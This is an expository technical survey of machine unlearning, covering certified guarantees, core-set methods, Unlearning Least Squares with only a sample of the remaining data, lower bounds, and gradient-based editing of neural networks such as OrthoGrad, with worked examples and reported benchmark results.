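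The rates in the table also assume strong convexity, meaning the error curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The model then has a single best set of parameters, and a small change in the data cannot move those parameters far. Neural networks do not satisfy this assumption, and neither does least squares with fewer examples than parameters, which has no single best fit. A penalty on large weights restores strong convexity, but it also pulls the weights away from the values that fit the data best.

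Another assumption is that there is a limit on how large the gradient from any single example can be. Allouah and colleagues note that this rules out ordinary least squares with unrestricted weights, because the gradient grows without limit as the error grows. To apply the bounds to the earlier least-squares examples, the owner would have to limit the size of the weights and the data.

The standard assumptions tend to fail when a model has about as many parameters as examples. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) proves that a few Newton steps can still unlearn accurately in this case if the number of deletions grows more slowly than $n^{1/4}$ divided by a power of $\log n$. The fourth root of 10,000 is 10, so this limit is much stricter than the 1,000 deletions in the table.

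The Newton and influence updates also assume that training reached the exact minimum. *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this assumption by estimating how each example affected every step of training. The method stores the total effect as one vector per example, and deleting an example then only requires adding its vector to the parameters. Preparing the vectors takes on the order of $n^2p$ operations, which is feasible when $n$ is small, but the method's theoretical guarantee weakens as $n$ falls.

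Choosing a model's settings can undermine any of these certificates. Owners often try several penalty strengths and keep the one that predicts best on held-out parts of the training data. The deleted example may have influenced that choice, and updating the parameters does not remove that influence. Suriyakumar and Wilson prove that the approximate methods known in 2022 fail to unlearn in such cases. The problem is probably worse in small datasets, where one example can more easily change which setting is chosen. This gives the clinic another reason to choose its settings again when it retrains.

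### Forget examples unlike the rest

So far the deleted examples have come from the population the model will face, but they may instead be out of distribution, for instance because a sensor failed or someone entered false data. Deleting such examples leaves a fair sample of the population the model will face, so the $(f/n)^2$ term disappears from Allouah and colleagues' bound. The retrained model's accuracy then depends only on how many good examples remain.

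Finding that model quickly is difficult. Suppose 99 measurements average 5 and a faulty one reads 10,000, making the overall average about 105. Once the faulty measurement is deleted, a method that adjusts the estimate in small steps must move it from 105 to 5, much further than if it had started from zero. Allouah and colleagues prove that a single example can push the original model arbitrarily far from the retrained one, which can make unlearning slower than retraining. An attacker could exploit this by contributing extreme examples and then asking for their deletion.

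Influence updates also underestimate the effect of removing such examples. An example with unusual inputs has high leverage, and at a leverage of 0.9 the true change in the weights is ten times the influence estimate.

Allouah and colleagues propose limiting the effect of outliers during the original training. At each step, their algorithm discards the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest gradient values for each parameter and averages the rest. Unlearning then starts from a model close to the retrained one, whatever the forget set contains. In their test on a synthetic regression task with 1,000 examples, some with shifted labels, unlearning could take ten times as long without the trimming.

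Trimming is harder to justify for a small dataset. With 40 examples and $f = 5$, each average uses only 30 gradients, so the model loses information even before anyone requests a deletion. Trimming may also discard the gradients of genuine but rare cases, which can look like outliers when there are only one or two of them.

### Learning from fewer points

Training a model on only some of the examples also makes deletion easier. Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025) propose a definition of unlearning that makes this worthwhile in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*. Suppose a system picks 100 of 10,000 examples at random, trains on those and discards the rest. Deleting one of the other 9,900 requires no work, because the model never used it. If the deleted example is one of the 100, the owner retrains on the remaining 99.

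This procedure does not meet the standard definition, because retraining from scratch would select a new set of 100 examples. Lu and colleagues argue that the difference does not matter for privacy, since an attacker can steal only what the system stores. Their definition compares the model and everything else in storage after a deletion with those of a system trained on a fixed subset of the data, called the core set, minus the deleted examples. If the core set is the entire dataset, this requirement is at least as strict as the standard one.

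Their algorithm for linear classification chooses the core set by a leverage rule. It goes through the examples in order and keeps one with inputs $x$ if

$$x^\top A^{-1} x > n^{-\kappa}$$

where $A$ summarises the inputs of the examples kept so far and $\kappa$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The left-hand side is large when few of the kept examples resemble the new one. The rule never looks at the labels, and deleting a kept example can only make the others more distinctive. They all still qualify, so the owner can subtract the deleted example with the Sherman–Morrison formula without choosing a new core set. In the experiments, this was much faster and used much less memory than sharded training, Newton updates or full retraining, with comparable accuracy.

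The algorithm needs many similar examples to save work. The core set contains at most about $pn^{\kappa}\log n$ examples. With ten parameters, $\kappa = 0.5$ and constants of 1, that is about 138,000 out of a million, so at least 86% of random deletions require no work. For a dataset of 100, the formula gives 460, so the core set might include every example, and every deletion would then require work. A higher $\kappa$ allows more deletions from the core set but enlarges it and weakens the accuracy guarantee.

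Choosing a small core set anyway would lower accuracy before any deletions. If the clinic trained on 20 of its 60 scans, two thirds of deletions would require no change to the model. But after 15 random withdrawals, an average of 15 of those 20 scans would remain, compared with 45 if the clinic had used all its data and retrained.

The leverage rule keeps unusual examples and skips common ones, so people with unusual records are more likely to be in the core set. Lu and colleagues find that their algorithm can handle fewer deletions in total when requests come mainly from such people.

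## How much a small sample of the remaining data can recover

The Newton update needs either the remaining data or a curvature matrix that the owner stored during training. An engineer with neither may still have the trained model, the forget set and a small sample of the remaining data. Xie and colleagues asked how close any method can come to retraining with only these three inputs. For least squares, they determined this limit up to a constant factor and gave a simple formula that achieves it.

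### Estimating the curvature from a sample

Write $G_A(w)$ for the total gradient of the error over a set of examples $A$ when the model has parameters $w$. At the trained parameters $\hat w$, the gradients over the full training set add up to zero, so those of the remaining data and the forget set $S$ cancel:

$$G_{D \setminus S}(\hat w) = -G_S(\hat w)$$

At the retrained parameters, the gradients of the remaining data add up to zero on their own. Subtracting the equation above gives

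$$G_{D \setminus S}(w_{\text{retrained}}) - G_{D \setminus S}(\hat w) = G_S(\hat w)$$

The engineer can compute the right-hand side from the model and the forget set. The left-hand side involves all the remaining data, so Xie and colleagues estimate it from the accessible sample $\tilde D$. With $N_r$ remaining examples and $\tilde n_r$ in the sample, the new parameters $w$ solve

$$\frac{N_r}{\tilde n_r}\Big(G_{\tilde D}(w) - G_{\tilde D}(\hat w)\Big) = G_S(\hat w)$$

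For squared error, the solution is a formula they call Unlearning Least Squares (ULS):

$$w_{\text{ULS}} = \hat w - \frac{\tilde n_r}{N_r}\big(\tilde X^\top \tilde X\big)^{-1} X_S^\top r_S$$

Here $\tilde X$ holds the inputs of the accessible sample, $X_S$ those of the forget set, and $r_S$ the original model's errors on the forget set. This is the Newton update with an estimated curvature. If the sample contains all the remaining data, the update gives exactly the retrained model.

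A model predicts $y$ as a slope times $x$. The remaining examples, written as $(x, y)$, are (1, 4), (2, 0) and (3, 8), and the example to forget is (1, 5). Training on all four examples gives a slope of 2.2, and retraining on the remaining three gives 2. The table shows the results when an engineer has access to only two of the remaining examples.

| Accessible examples | ULS | Fit to those two alone |
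|---|---|---|
| $x = 1$ and $x = 3$ | 2.01 | 2.80 |
| $x = 1$ and $x = 2$ | 1.83 | 0.80 |
| $x = 2$ and $x = 3$ | 2.06 | 1.85 |

ULS comes closer to 2 in every row, and it also improves on the original slope. The gap to retraining has an exact form that explains why:

$$w_{\text{ULS}} - w_{\text{retrained}} = \tilde\Sigma^{-1}\,(\hat\Sigma - \tilde\Sigma)\,(w_{\text{retrained}} - \hat w)$$

where $\hat\Sigma$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over the remaining data and $\tilde\Sigma$ is the same average over the sample. The gap is therefore the distance the model has to move, multiplied by the relative error in the estimated curvature. In the table's top row, the sample's average of $x^2$ is 5 instead of 4.67, so the update falls 7% short of the 0.2 it should cover. A model fitted to the sample alone has to learn everything from two noisy examples.

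The formula does not use the sample's labels, because the trained model already contains the information from the remaining labels. An engineer could probably use new, unlabelled records instead, as long as they came from the same population. A clinic, for example, might use recent scans that nobody has diagnosed yet.

### Lost data and limited access

Let $w^*$ be the parameters that would best fit an unlimited supply of data like the remaining data. Xie and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

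$$\lVert w_{\text{ULS}} - w^* \rVert \le C\left(\sqrt{\frac{p}{N_r}} + \omega_f\,\delta\,\sqrt{\frac{p}{\tilde n_r}}\right)$$

where $p$ is the number of parameters, $\omega_f$ is the share of the training set to be forgotten, and $C$ is a constant. The symbol $\delta$ is the distance between $w^*$ and the parameters that would best fit data like the forget set. It has nothing to do with the $\delta$ of certified unlearning.

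The term $\sqrt{p/N_r}$ is the error from having less data, which a retrained model also has. The other term is the error from using only a sample of the remaining data. It is a product because the deletion should move the model by roughly $\omega_f\delta$, and estimating the curvature from $\tilde n_r$ examples gives a relative error of roughly $\sqrt{p/\tilde n_r}$.

In the next table, all constants are 1, $p = 20$, $\delta = 1$, and the forget set is one fifth of the data. The entries are distances from $w^*$, so lower is better.

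| | 10,000 examples, sample of 200 | 500 examples, sample of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost data | 0.050 | 0.224 |
| Limited access | 0.063 | 0.089 |
| ULS, total | 0.113 | 0.313 |
| Original model, unchanged | 0.245 | 0.400 |
| Fit to the sample alone | 0.316 | 0.447 |

With 10,000 examples, limited access to the remaining data accounts for more than half of the error, so obtaining more of that data would help considerably. With 500 examples, most of the error comes from having only 400 left, and full access to them would reduce the error by only 0.089.

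Limited access to the remaining data stops being the main problem once the sample contains about $(\omega_f\delta)^2 N_r$ examples. In these two cases, that is 4% of the remaining data, or 320 of 8,000 examples and 16 of 400. But 16 examples are too few to estimate the curvature of a model with 20 parameters, because $\tilde X^\top\tilde X$ has no inverse. In a small dataset, the number of parameters therefore sets the minimum sample size.

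A sample only slightly larger than $p$ also causes large errors. With standard normal inputs, the estimated inverse curvature is too large by a factor of about $\tilde n_r/(\tilde n_r - p - 1)$ on average. With 20 parameters, ULS overshoots by 12% when 200 examples are accessible, but with 25 examples it moves the model more than six times as far as it should, which is worse than leaving the model unchanged. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that $p$ is much smaller than both the sample and the forget set. It also assumes that the data have no extreme tails and that the inputs vary in every direction.

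### What no method can beat

Xie and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. For any method that uses only the trained model, the forget set and the accessible sample, there is a case in which its error is at least

$$c\left(\sqrt{\frac{p}{N_r}} + \omega_f\,\delta\,\sqrt{\frac{p}{\tilde n_r}}\right)$$

with at least some fixed probability, where $c$ is another constant. The result requires that at least half the data remain, that $\omega_f\delta$ is at most 1, and that $p$ is at most a small multiple of both $\tilde n_r$ and $\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the size of the full training set. With 10,000 examples, $\sqrt N$ is 100, comfortably above 20 parameters. With 500 it is 22, so the bound may not cover the smaller case in the table.

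Reaching this rate requires both the trained model and the forget set. Xie and colleagues compare ULS with a transfer-learning method that fits the sample while penalising distance from the trained model, but does not use the forget set. That method is only guaranteed to match the better of two simple options, leaving the model unchanged or fitting the sample alone. In the larger case, its guarantee is 0.245, compared with 0.113 for ULS.

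When the forget set is very unlike the rest, ULS can do worse than fitting the sample alone. If $\delta$ were 10 in the larger case, the error due to limited access would be 0.63, twice the error of fitting the 200 accessible examples. A variant called ULS+ also rewards a good fit to the sample, which limits this error to about $\sqrt{p/\tilde n_r}$, or 0.32. ULS+ needs the sample's labels, and the engineer has to choose how much weight to give them.

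### Simulations, reviews and hospital stays

In their main simulations, Xie and colleagues used 20,000 remaining examples, 1,000 examples to forget and up to 100 parameters. Across all settings, ULS came close to retraining. It had lower error than the original model, a model trained on the sample alone, or gradient-difference training, which raises error on the forget set while lowering it on the sample. The next table gives the average standard deviation of one estimated coefficient, with 50 parameters and $\delta = 2$.

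| Accessible sample | ULS | Sample alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.0081 | 0.0226 |
| 4,000 | 0.0075 | 0.0159 |
| 6,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0130 |

Retraining on all 20,000 remaining examples would give about 0.0071, so a tenth of them was enough to come within 15% of that figure. But even the smallest sample had 40 examples per parameter, so these simulations are of little use to an engineer who has only a few dozen examples.

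To test ULS on real data, Xie and colleagues predicted Yelp ratings from counts of 1,500 common words. They treated the shortest and longest tenths of the reviews as outliers to forget, which left 129,144 training reviews, and gave the engineer a tenth of those. ULS predicted ratings almost as well as retraining, while the original model and a model trained only on the sample did clearly worse. Retraining took 0.44 seconds and ULS 0.25, so the benefit of ULS here was needing much less data, not speed.

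Their other dataset, 7,602 hospital records from the large British health study UK Biobank, was closer to the clinic's situation. The task was to predict the length of a stay. The forget set was 577 stays of more than 38 days, and the accessible sample was a tenth of the 5,619 remaining training records, or about 560 records for 16 predictors. ULS and ULS+ had lower prediction errors than the original model, a model trained on the sample alone, and gradient-difference training.

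The hospital data also show how much information the trained model adds to a small sample. ULS estimated that having an operation increased the logarithm of the length of stay by 0.158, plus or minus 0.029. The sample alone gave 0.181, plus or minus 0.078. The engineer would need about seven times as many records to get an interval as narrow as the ULS one from the sample alone.

In both datasets, the test examples resembled the remaining data. The reviews were of ordinary length, and the hospital stays lasted 38 days or less. The results therefore measure how well ULS removes the influence of unusual cases on predictions for ordinary ones. A hospital that also needed to predict long stays might prefer the original model.

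*Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that in neural networks, too, a larger sample of the remaining data brings the edited model closer to a retrained one, for samples of up to 35,000 examples.

### Correcting bias without a privacy guarantee

Xie and colleagues designed ULS to correct the bias that outliers or faulty data introduce. They do not require the result to be indistinguishable from retraining, so ULS adds no noise and provides no $\varepsilon$ guarantee. When people withdraw at random, their data resemble everyone else's, so $\delta$ is close to zero and the original model has hardly any bias to correct. The reason to unlearn is then privacy, which ULS does not guarantee.

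In the case with 10,000 examples, the gap from retraining is about 0.063. Under the earlier formula, certifying the result with $\varepsilon = 1$ would require adding noise with a standard deviation of about 0.31 to each of the 20 parameters, which would move the model by about 1.4 in total. Fitting a model to the 200 accessible examples alone gives an error of only 0.316 and never uses the forget set, so this simpler method would be better for a privacy request like this one. The gap would be about a tenth as large if the forget set resembled the rest of the data, but a certificate also has to cover forget sets that don't.

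Using data from another source makes certification harder. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) replaces the remaining data with a surrogate dataset, and the noise it requires grows with the difference between the two datasets' distributions.

### No remaining data at all

Without access to a sample of the remaining data, the engineer cannot estimate the curvature and faces the same problem as in the earlier threshold example. Radić and colleagues show that this problem also affects ridge regression on examples that come from separate categories and are labelled $+1$ or $-1$. If the penalty on large weights is 1, the model's estimate for a category is the sum of its labels divided by one more than the number of examples in that category. The table compares two such datasets of eight examples each.

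| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Category A | one $+1$, one $-1$ | three $+1$, three $-1$ |
| Category B | three $+1$, three $-1$ | one $+1$, one $-1$ |
| Original estimates for A and B | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Estimate for A after deleting one of its $+1$ examples | $-0.50$ | $-0.17$ |

If a procedure receives only the model and the deleted example, its best compromise is $-0.33$, which is wrong by 0.17 for either dataset. Even one randomly chosen remaining example would help distinguish the datasets, because it would come from category A with probability 1/7 in dataset 1 and 5/7 in dataset 2.

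The problem is worst when data are scarce. If every count in the table were 1,000 times as large, the two correct estimates would be $-0.0005$ and $-0.00017$, and few users would notice the difference.

Other learners can be more sensitive to deletions. For example, a model that returns the median gives 0 for both $-10, -10, 0, 0, 0$ and $0, 0, 0, 10, 10$. Deleting two zeros from each dataset changes the medians to $-10$ and 10. For the hard-margin support vector machine, Radić and colleagues construct two datasets that give the same classifier, but after one deletion the correct boundaries are at right angles.

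They turn such collisions into a lower bound on $\varepsilon$. Suppose $K$ datasets give the same trained model but have well-separated retrained models after the same deletion. Let $u$ be the probability that the procedure, given a retrained model and an empty deletion request, moves it out of its own neighbourhood. A useful procedure keeps $u$ small. In the strictest form of certified unlearning, with no additive slack, their bound becomes

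$$e^{\varepsilon} \ge \max\left\{K(1-u),\ \frac{1-1/K}{u}\right\}$$

With two datasets, the procedure's output has the same distribution for both and can't be in both neighbourhoods at once, so for at least one dataset it must miss the correct neighbourhood at least half the time. If $u$ is 1%, the ratio of that probability to $u$ is at least 50, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 3.9. By the same bound, no finite $\varepsilon$ works for the support vector machine, because its retrained weights can be arbitrarily far apart, which lets $u$ shrink towards zero. That result depends on the length of the weight vector, since the distance would be limited if the learner returned only the vector's direction.

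Collisions are common among learners that minimise the number of training mistakes. Suppose $\tau$ labelled examples are always enough to single out any one rule from the rest. Radić and colleagues fill the forget set with $\tau + 1$ copies of the examples that single out one rule, and let the remaining data single out another. The copies outweigh the remaining data, so the original model is the same whichever rule the remaining data single out. For simple thresholds, where $\tau$ is 2, this takes at most eight examples, six of which are in the forget set.

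### How much the model would have to store

Radić and colleagues also calculate how much the earlier threshold learner would have to store to avoid these collisions. Suppose there are 100 training examples, each at a random position within its own block of 1,024 possible positions. The usual output, a single position, takes 10 bits. If the owner must be able to honour any request to delete up to 50 examples, many different examples could become the new threshold. By their bound, the learner must then store at least 500 bits for exact recovery, though the requirement is lower for approximate unlearning.

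*Ticketed Learning-Unlearning Schemes* (2023) had already used a similar argument with datasets in which each example appears either once or twice. Deleting one copy changes the correct model only if no other copy remains, so the system must store roughly one bit for every possible example.

For least squares, the curvature matrix is enough, and a model with 20 parameters needs only 210 numbers for it, which is little compared with a large dataset. But the clinic's 45 remaining scans, with 20 measurements each, amount to only 900 numbers, so storing the matrix instead would save little space. The owner must also update the matrix after each deletion, because it contains information about the deleted examples.

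### The order of training

A different obstacle affects models that train in stages. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) studied methods that use only gradients from the forget set. They considered two linear models, each with more parameters than examples. The models train on the same two datasets in opposite orders, so they end up with slightly different weights. Gradient ascent then magnifies the difference. In a model with one weight and a forget example at $x = 1$, each step multiplies the difference by $1 + 2\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. With $\eta = 0.05$, the difference is 117 times as large after 50 steps.

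The two models therefore cannot both stay close to the same retrained model. Retraining in stages also depends on the order, so each model could instead have its own target. Even then, at least one model must eventually move far from its target, because the targets are fixed while the difference between the models keeps growing.

Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on four datasets in four different orders, then applied the same unlearning method to a set of safety examples. The change in accuracy on school mathematics problems varied by more than 20 percentage points between orders. Forgetting was usually slowest when the model had learned the safety examples last. These experiments show that the result depends on training history, but the researchers did not measure which order gave a model closest to a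 retrained one.

Neither impossibility result means that unlearning must fail in every case. Radić and colleagues note that forget-only methods can work when a request barely changes the model or when other knowledge replaces the remaining data. In the least-squares case with 10,000 examples, an engineer who knew that the inputs were standard normal could calculate the expected curvature without any sample. The penalty for limited access would then be about 0.01, compared with 0.063 for an engineer who had 200 of the remaining examples but did not know the distribution.

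## Editing neural networks with few remaining examples

Unlearning Least Squares has to invert a curvature matrix, which is easy for a model with 20 parameters. For an image classifier with 86 million parameters, the matrix would have about 7 quadrillion entries. Engineers therefore usually edit neural networks in many small steps, much as they train them. A typical step raises the error on the forget set and lowers it on the accessible sample:

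$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\big[\alpha\,\bar g_r - (1-\alpha)\,g_f\big]$$

Here $\bar g_r$ and $g_f$ are the average gradients over batches from the accessible sample and the forget set, respectively, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two gradients. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives plain gradient ascent, while using both terms gives gradient-difference training, of which NegGrad+ is a common version. SCRUB uses the original model as a teacher and trains the new model to match its outputs on the accessible sample and differ from them on the forget set. GDR-GMA removes any conflicting part of the two average gradients and rescales the step.

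Unlearning methods that edit a neural network can damage it even when all the remaining data are available. A small sample makes the damage harder to detect and repair.

### Why gradient ascent harms accuracy

In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) attribute the damage from unlearning to similarity between the forget set and the remaining data. When the two are similar, raising the error on the forget set tends to raise it on the remaining data too.

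A simple case of their analysis has a model with a single weight $w$ and identical training examples. The error on each example is $e^{-w}$, and training adds a penalty of $\lambda w^2/2$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the best weight is 1.75. Deleting a few examples leaves the average error unchanged, so retraining gives 1.75 again. Gradient-difference training with equal weight on both terms instead minimises

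$$e^{-w} - e^{-w} + \frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$$

The two errors cancel and only the penalty remains, so the weight $w$ falls to zero and the model loses everything it learned. Even if ascent counts only a tenth as much as descent, $w$ falls to 1.68. Stopping early does not help, because every step moves the model further from the retrained one. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues show numerically that the same thing can happen when the two sets are only partly alike.

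Random deletions come close to this case. As in the earlier CIFAR-100 experiment, a retrained model's accuracy on $f$ randomly chosen forgotten examples should be close to its test accuracy:

$$\Pr\big[\,|a_{\text{test}} - a_{\text{forget}}| \ge d\,\big] \le 2e^{-2fd^2}$$

With 5,000 forgotten examples, the two accuracies would differ by 3 points or more at most about once in 4,000 deletions. An edited model with a much larger difference has therefore not matched retraining, whichever accuracy is higher. With the clinic's 15 scans, the bound still allows a difference of 35 points one time in 20, so accuracy on such a small forget set is little help in deciding when to stop editing.

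Further training on the remaining data does not always repair the damage. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues give an example with 14 training examples at four positions: five negatives at −1, four positives at 1, one negative at 3 and four positives at 4. The original two-parameter model gets only the negative at 3 wrong. Suppose two of the positives at 4 must be deleted. Retraining without them keeps the same boundary and classifies 11 of the 12 remaining examples correctly. In gradient-difference training, the two deleted positives cancel the two remaining at 4, so the model moves to a boundary that fits the other ten examples and gets both remaining positives at 4 wrong. Because this boundary is a local minimum, ordinary training on all 12 examples would leave the model there.

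They also tested gradient ascent on CIFAR-10, with and without training on the remaining data, and compared the predictions of 100 edited networks with those of 100 retrained ones. Most settings either barely changed the networks or broke them. When the forget set was only ten random images, some runs of plain ascent seemed to succeed. But they could identify those runs only by comparing them with the retrained networks, because they had no other way to find the right step size or stopping time.

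### Damage to related examples

Unlearning often harms the remaining examples that most resemble the forget set. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, trained a network to sort CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad groups of five classes each. They then tried to make it forget aquarium fish, one of the five classes in the fish group. The unlearning method GDR-GMA lowered test accuracy on the other four kinds of fish from 80.00% to 22.33%, but accuracy on the 95 unrelated classes fell only from 85.33% to 79.93%. Another method, DELETE, lowered accuracy to 2.83% on the related fish and 82.09% on the unrelated classes. Averaged over all 99 remaining classes, DELETE's accuracy fell only from 85.1% to 78.9%, so the average alone would not reveal that the network had almost stopped recognising the other fish.

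A small accessible sample would contain few of the images that could prevent this. Among 500 random images from the remaining classes, about 20 would show the related fish, so those images would contribute only 4% of the sample's average error.

Part of the damage comes from Cheng and colleagues' goal of making accuracy on aquarium fish as low as possible. A network retrained without aquarium fish would probably still place many of them in the fish group, because it would have learned from the other four kinds. Further training on only the remaining data left accuracy at 62.33% on aquarium fish and 77.83% on the related fish, which may be closer to what retraining would give.

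Their method has two stages. The first raises the error on the forget set while holding the error on unrelated classes at its original level. The second trains on the related classes, removing from each step the part that would change the average error on the unrelated classes or the forget set.

A network can still recognise some forgotten images when the average error on the forget set is held fixed. If three forgotten images each have an error of 3, changing the errors to 0.1, 3 and 5.9 leaves the average at 3, but the network now recognises one of them. Cheng and colleagues therefore sort the forget set's errors before and after each change and penalise differences between the two lists. With this penalty, test accuracy was 2.33% on aquarium fish, 78.17% on related fish and 81.10% on the rest. Without it, accuracy was 14.33% on aquarium fish and 87.00% on related fish. The experiments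 used the full remaining data, so they do not show how many related images the second stage needs.

### What goes wrong with a small sample

The accessible examples can protect a network against only some kinds of damage. A small change to the weights alters the error on an example in proportion to the overlap between that change and the example's gradient. Each example therefore constrains the change in only one direction, and 10,000 images constrain at most 10,000 directions in a network with 86 million parameters. A change can leave the error on every accessible image the same and still raise the error on other images.

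Training repeatedly on a small sample also leads to overfitting. Shamsian and colleagues measured this by training their original models further on the accessible sample, without gradient ascent. In the Whisper experiment, the word error rate fell from 9.99% to 0.06% on the sample but rose from 11.08% to 13.67% on the test set. After further training on 10,000 images, an ImageNet classifier's accuracy rose to 99.94% on those images but fell from 81.06% to 75.03% on the test set.

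Overfitting may also weaken the protective part of the update. The usual training error is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct answer, and its gradient with respect to that answer's score has size $1-p$. Once the model has memorised the sample, $p$ is close to 1 and the protective gradient almost vanishes. On the forget set, the gradient grows as unlearning lowers $p$, becoming 50 times as large when $p$ falls from 0.99 to 0.50. This could explain why, in Shamsian and colleagues' experiments with Whisper, the error on the forgotten speaker stayed low through the early passes and then jumped, often within a single pass.

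### How OrthoGrad uses each example

Shamsian and colleagues designed OrthoGrad for cases where only a small sample of the retained data is available. It removes from the gradient ascent step every direction that would change the error on any retained example in the current batch, whereas GDR-GMA uses only the batch's average gradient.

Suppose a model has three parameters, two accessible examples have gradients $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(1, -1, 0)$, and the forget set has the gradient $(1, 2, 2)$. The two accessible gradients average $(1, 0, 0)$. Removing only this direction from the forget gradient leaves $(0, 2, 2)$. A small step in that direction does not change the average error on the two examples, but it raises one error and lowers the other by the same amount. OrthoGrad removes the directions of both accessible gradients and leaves $(0, 0, 2)$. A small step in this direction changes neither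 error.

In general, the method finds perpendicular unit vectors $q_1, \dots, q_k$ that span the gradients of the $k$ accessible examples in the batch, and replaces $g_f$ in the update with

$$g_f^{\perp} = g_f - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \langle g_f, q_i\rangle\, q_i$$

The method keeps the ordinary training term $\bar g_r$. The protection is only approximate because gradients change as the model's parameters change, and each step uses one batch.

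This projection removes most of the ascent. On CIFAR-10, the remaining gradient was about 23% as long as the original when the forget set was random. The increase in the forget set's error depends on the square of that length, so for the same step size, a projected step raises the error by only about 5% as much as an unprojected step. Projecting out a few hundred unrelated directions would remove almost nothing from a gradient with so many components, so the network must rely heavily on the same features for the forget set and the accessible images.

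OrthoGrad also limits which parameters can change. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the network's weight matrices and adds a correction to each, formed by multiplying two thin matrices. In the classifier with 86 million parameters, this leaves 884,000 to adjust. OrthoGrad took longer than most of the methods it was compared with. Forgetting random images with this classifier took about 44 minutes, compared with 18 for GDR-GMA. It also needs more memory because it handles a separate gradient for each example.

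### Removing a speaker from Whisper

In the Whisper experiment, SCRUB raised the test word error rate from 11.08% to 100%, NegGrad+ to 85.90%, GDR-GMA to 32.52% and OrthoGrad to 13.98%. These are averages over five speakers. The edited models also had error rates between 95% and 100% on new recordings of the forgotten speaker. OrthoGrad's test error rate is close to the 13.67% from further training alone, but overfitting is unlikely to be the cause, because its error rate on the accessible sample rose to 12.11%.

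The next table separates the effects of projection and low-rank adaptation. It shows the test word error, with its standard deviation across speakers, for versions without the ordinary training term.

| Direction removed from the ascent step | Whole network edited | Low-rank adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| The batch's average gradient | 29.42% ± 14.07 | 41.21% ± 25.67 |
| Each example's gradient | 26.87% ± 0.60 | 16.36% ± 0.32 |

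Protecting each example made the results far more consistent across speakers, though without low-rank adaptation it barely improved the average. Adding low-rank adaptation then lowered the error by 10.5 points, and adding the ordinary training term lowered it by another 2.4. It is unclear whether the rival methods also used low-rank adaptation. Shamsian and colleagues list it only in OrthoGrad's settings, but they excluded another method, SSD, from this experiment because it was unsuitable for low-rank adaptation. If GDR-GMA edited the whole network, much of its disadvantage may come from doing so rather than from averaging the gradients.

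### Accuracy kept by failing to forget

In the ImageNet experiment, Shamsian and colleagues tested the methods on ResNet18 and ViT (a vision transformer), with 5,000 random images to forget and 10,000 accessible. The aim was to lower accuracy on the forget set to the original model's test accuracy. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs.

| Method | ResNet18, forget set | ResNet18, test set | ViT, forget set | ViT, test set |
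|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.04 | 69.76 | 94.26 | 81.06 |
| Trained from scratch on the sample | 5.72 | 5.72 | 3.36 | 3.42 |
| Further training on the sample | 76.81 | 67.85 | 89.96 | 75.03 |
| Gradient ascent | 69.94 | 62.50 | 24.20 | 21.06 |
| NegGrad+ | 78.98 | 69.74 | 78.75 | 72.16 |
| SCRUB | 78.86 | 69.47 | 94.54 | 80.76 |
| GDR-GMA | 67.35 | 66.98 | 80.41 | 75.47 |
| OrthoGrad | 69.95 | 67.59 | 81.04 | 78.22 |

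On ResNet18, NegGrad+ and SCRUB had the best test accuracy among the unlearning methods because they barely changed the network. Two methods based on Fisher information and influence functions also kept test accuracy above 69.5% and forgot almost nothing. Of the methods in the table that reached the target, OrthoGrad had the highest test accuracy on both networks, but on ResNet18 it beat GDR-GMA by only 0.6 points.

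The choice of step size explains some of the failures to forget. For NegGrad+, the researchers chose a step size of 0.000001 for ResNet18, the smallest they had tried, and one a thousand times larger for ViT. The smaller step hardly changed ResNet18, while the larger one pushed ViT's forget-set accuracy below the target and lowered its test accuracy by about 9 points.

The difference between an edited model's forget-set and test accuracies is a better check than a target forget-set accuracy, because retraining would leave the difference close to zero. OrthoGrad reduced it from 9.3 points to 2.4 on ResNet18, and from 13.2 to 2.8 on ViT. Plain gradient ascent on ResNet18 reached the same forget-set accuracy as OrthoGrad but left a difference of 7.4 points, because it mostly made the network worse at classifying images in general.

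Larger forget sets lowered accuracy more when the accessible sample stayed the same. Forgetting 50,000 images instead of 5,000 lowered OrthoGrad's test accuracy on ResNet18 from 67.59% to 63.53%, and forgetting 200,000 lowered it to 62.35%. GDR-GMA's accuracy was within 0.6 points of OrthoGrad's in each case. The drop agrees in direction with Xie and colleagues' lower bound for least squares, in which limited access does more harm as the forgotten share grows. Some of the drop would occur even with perfect retraining, because fewer images would remain to learn from.

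### What more remaining data can repair

Shamsian and colleagues ran the random-deletion test on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 accessible images and again with all the remaining data. The original network scored 96% on the forget set and 82.0% on the test set. DUCK and SCAR, two methods in the next table, move a forgotten image's internal features towards those of a different class.

| Method | Forget set, 5,000 accessible | Test set, 5,000 accessible | Forget set, all accessible | Test set, all accessible |
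|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch on accessible data | 60.4 | 61.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| SCRUB | 40.2 | 38.6 | 55.6 | 55.2 |
| GDR-GMA | 81.8 | 71.6 | 81.1 | 73.2 |
| OrthoGrad | 81.2 | 73.4 | 81.4 | 73.3 |
| SCAR | 81.4 | 78.9 | 80.1 | 79.2 |
| DUCK | 86.5 | 78.0 | 81.7 | 82.0 |

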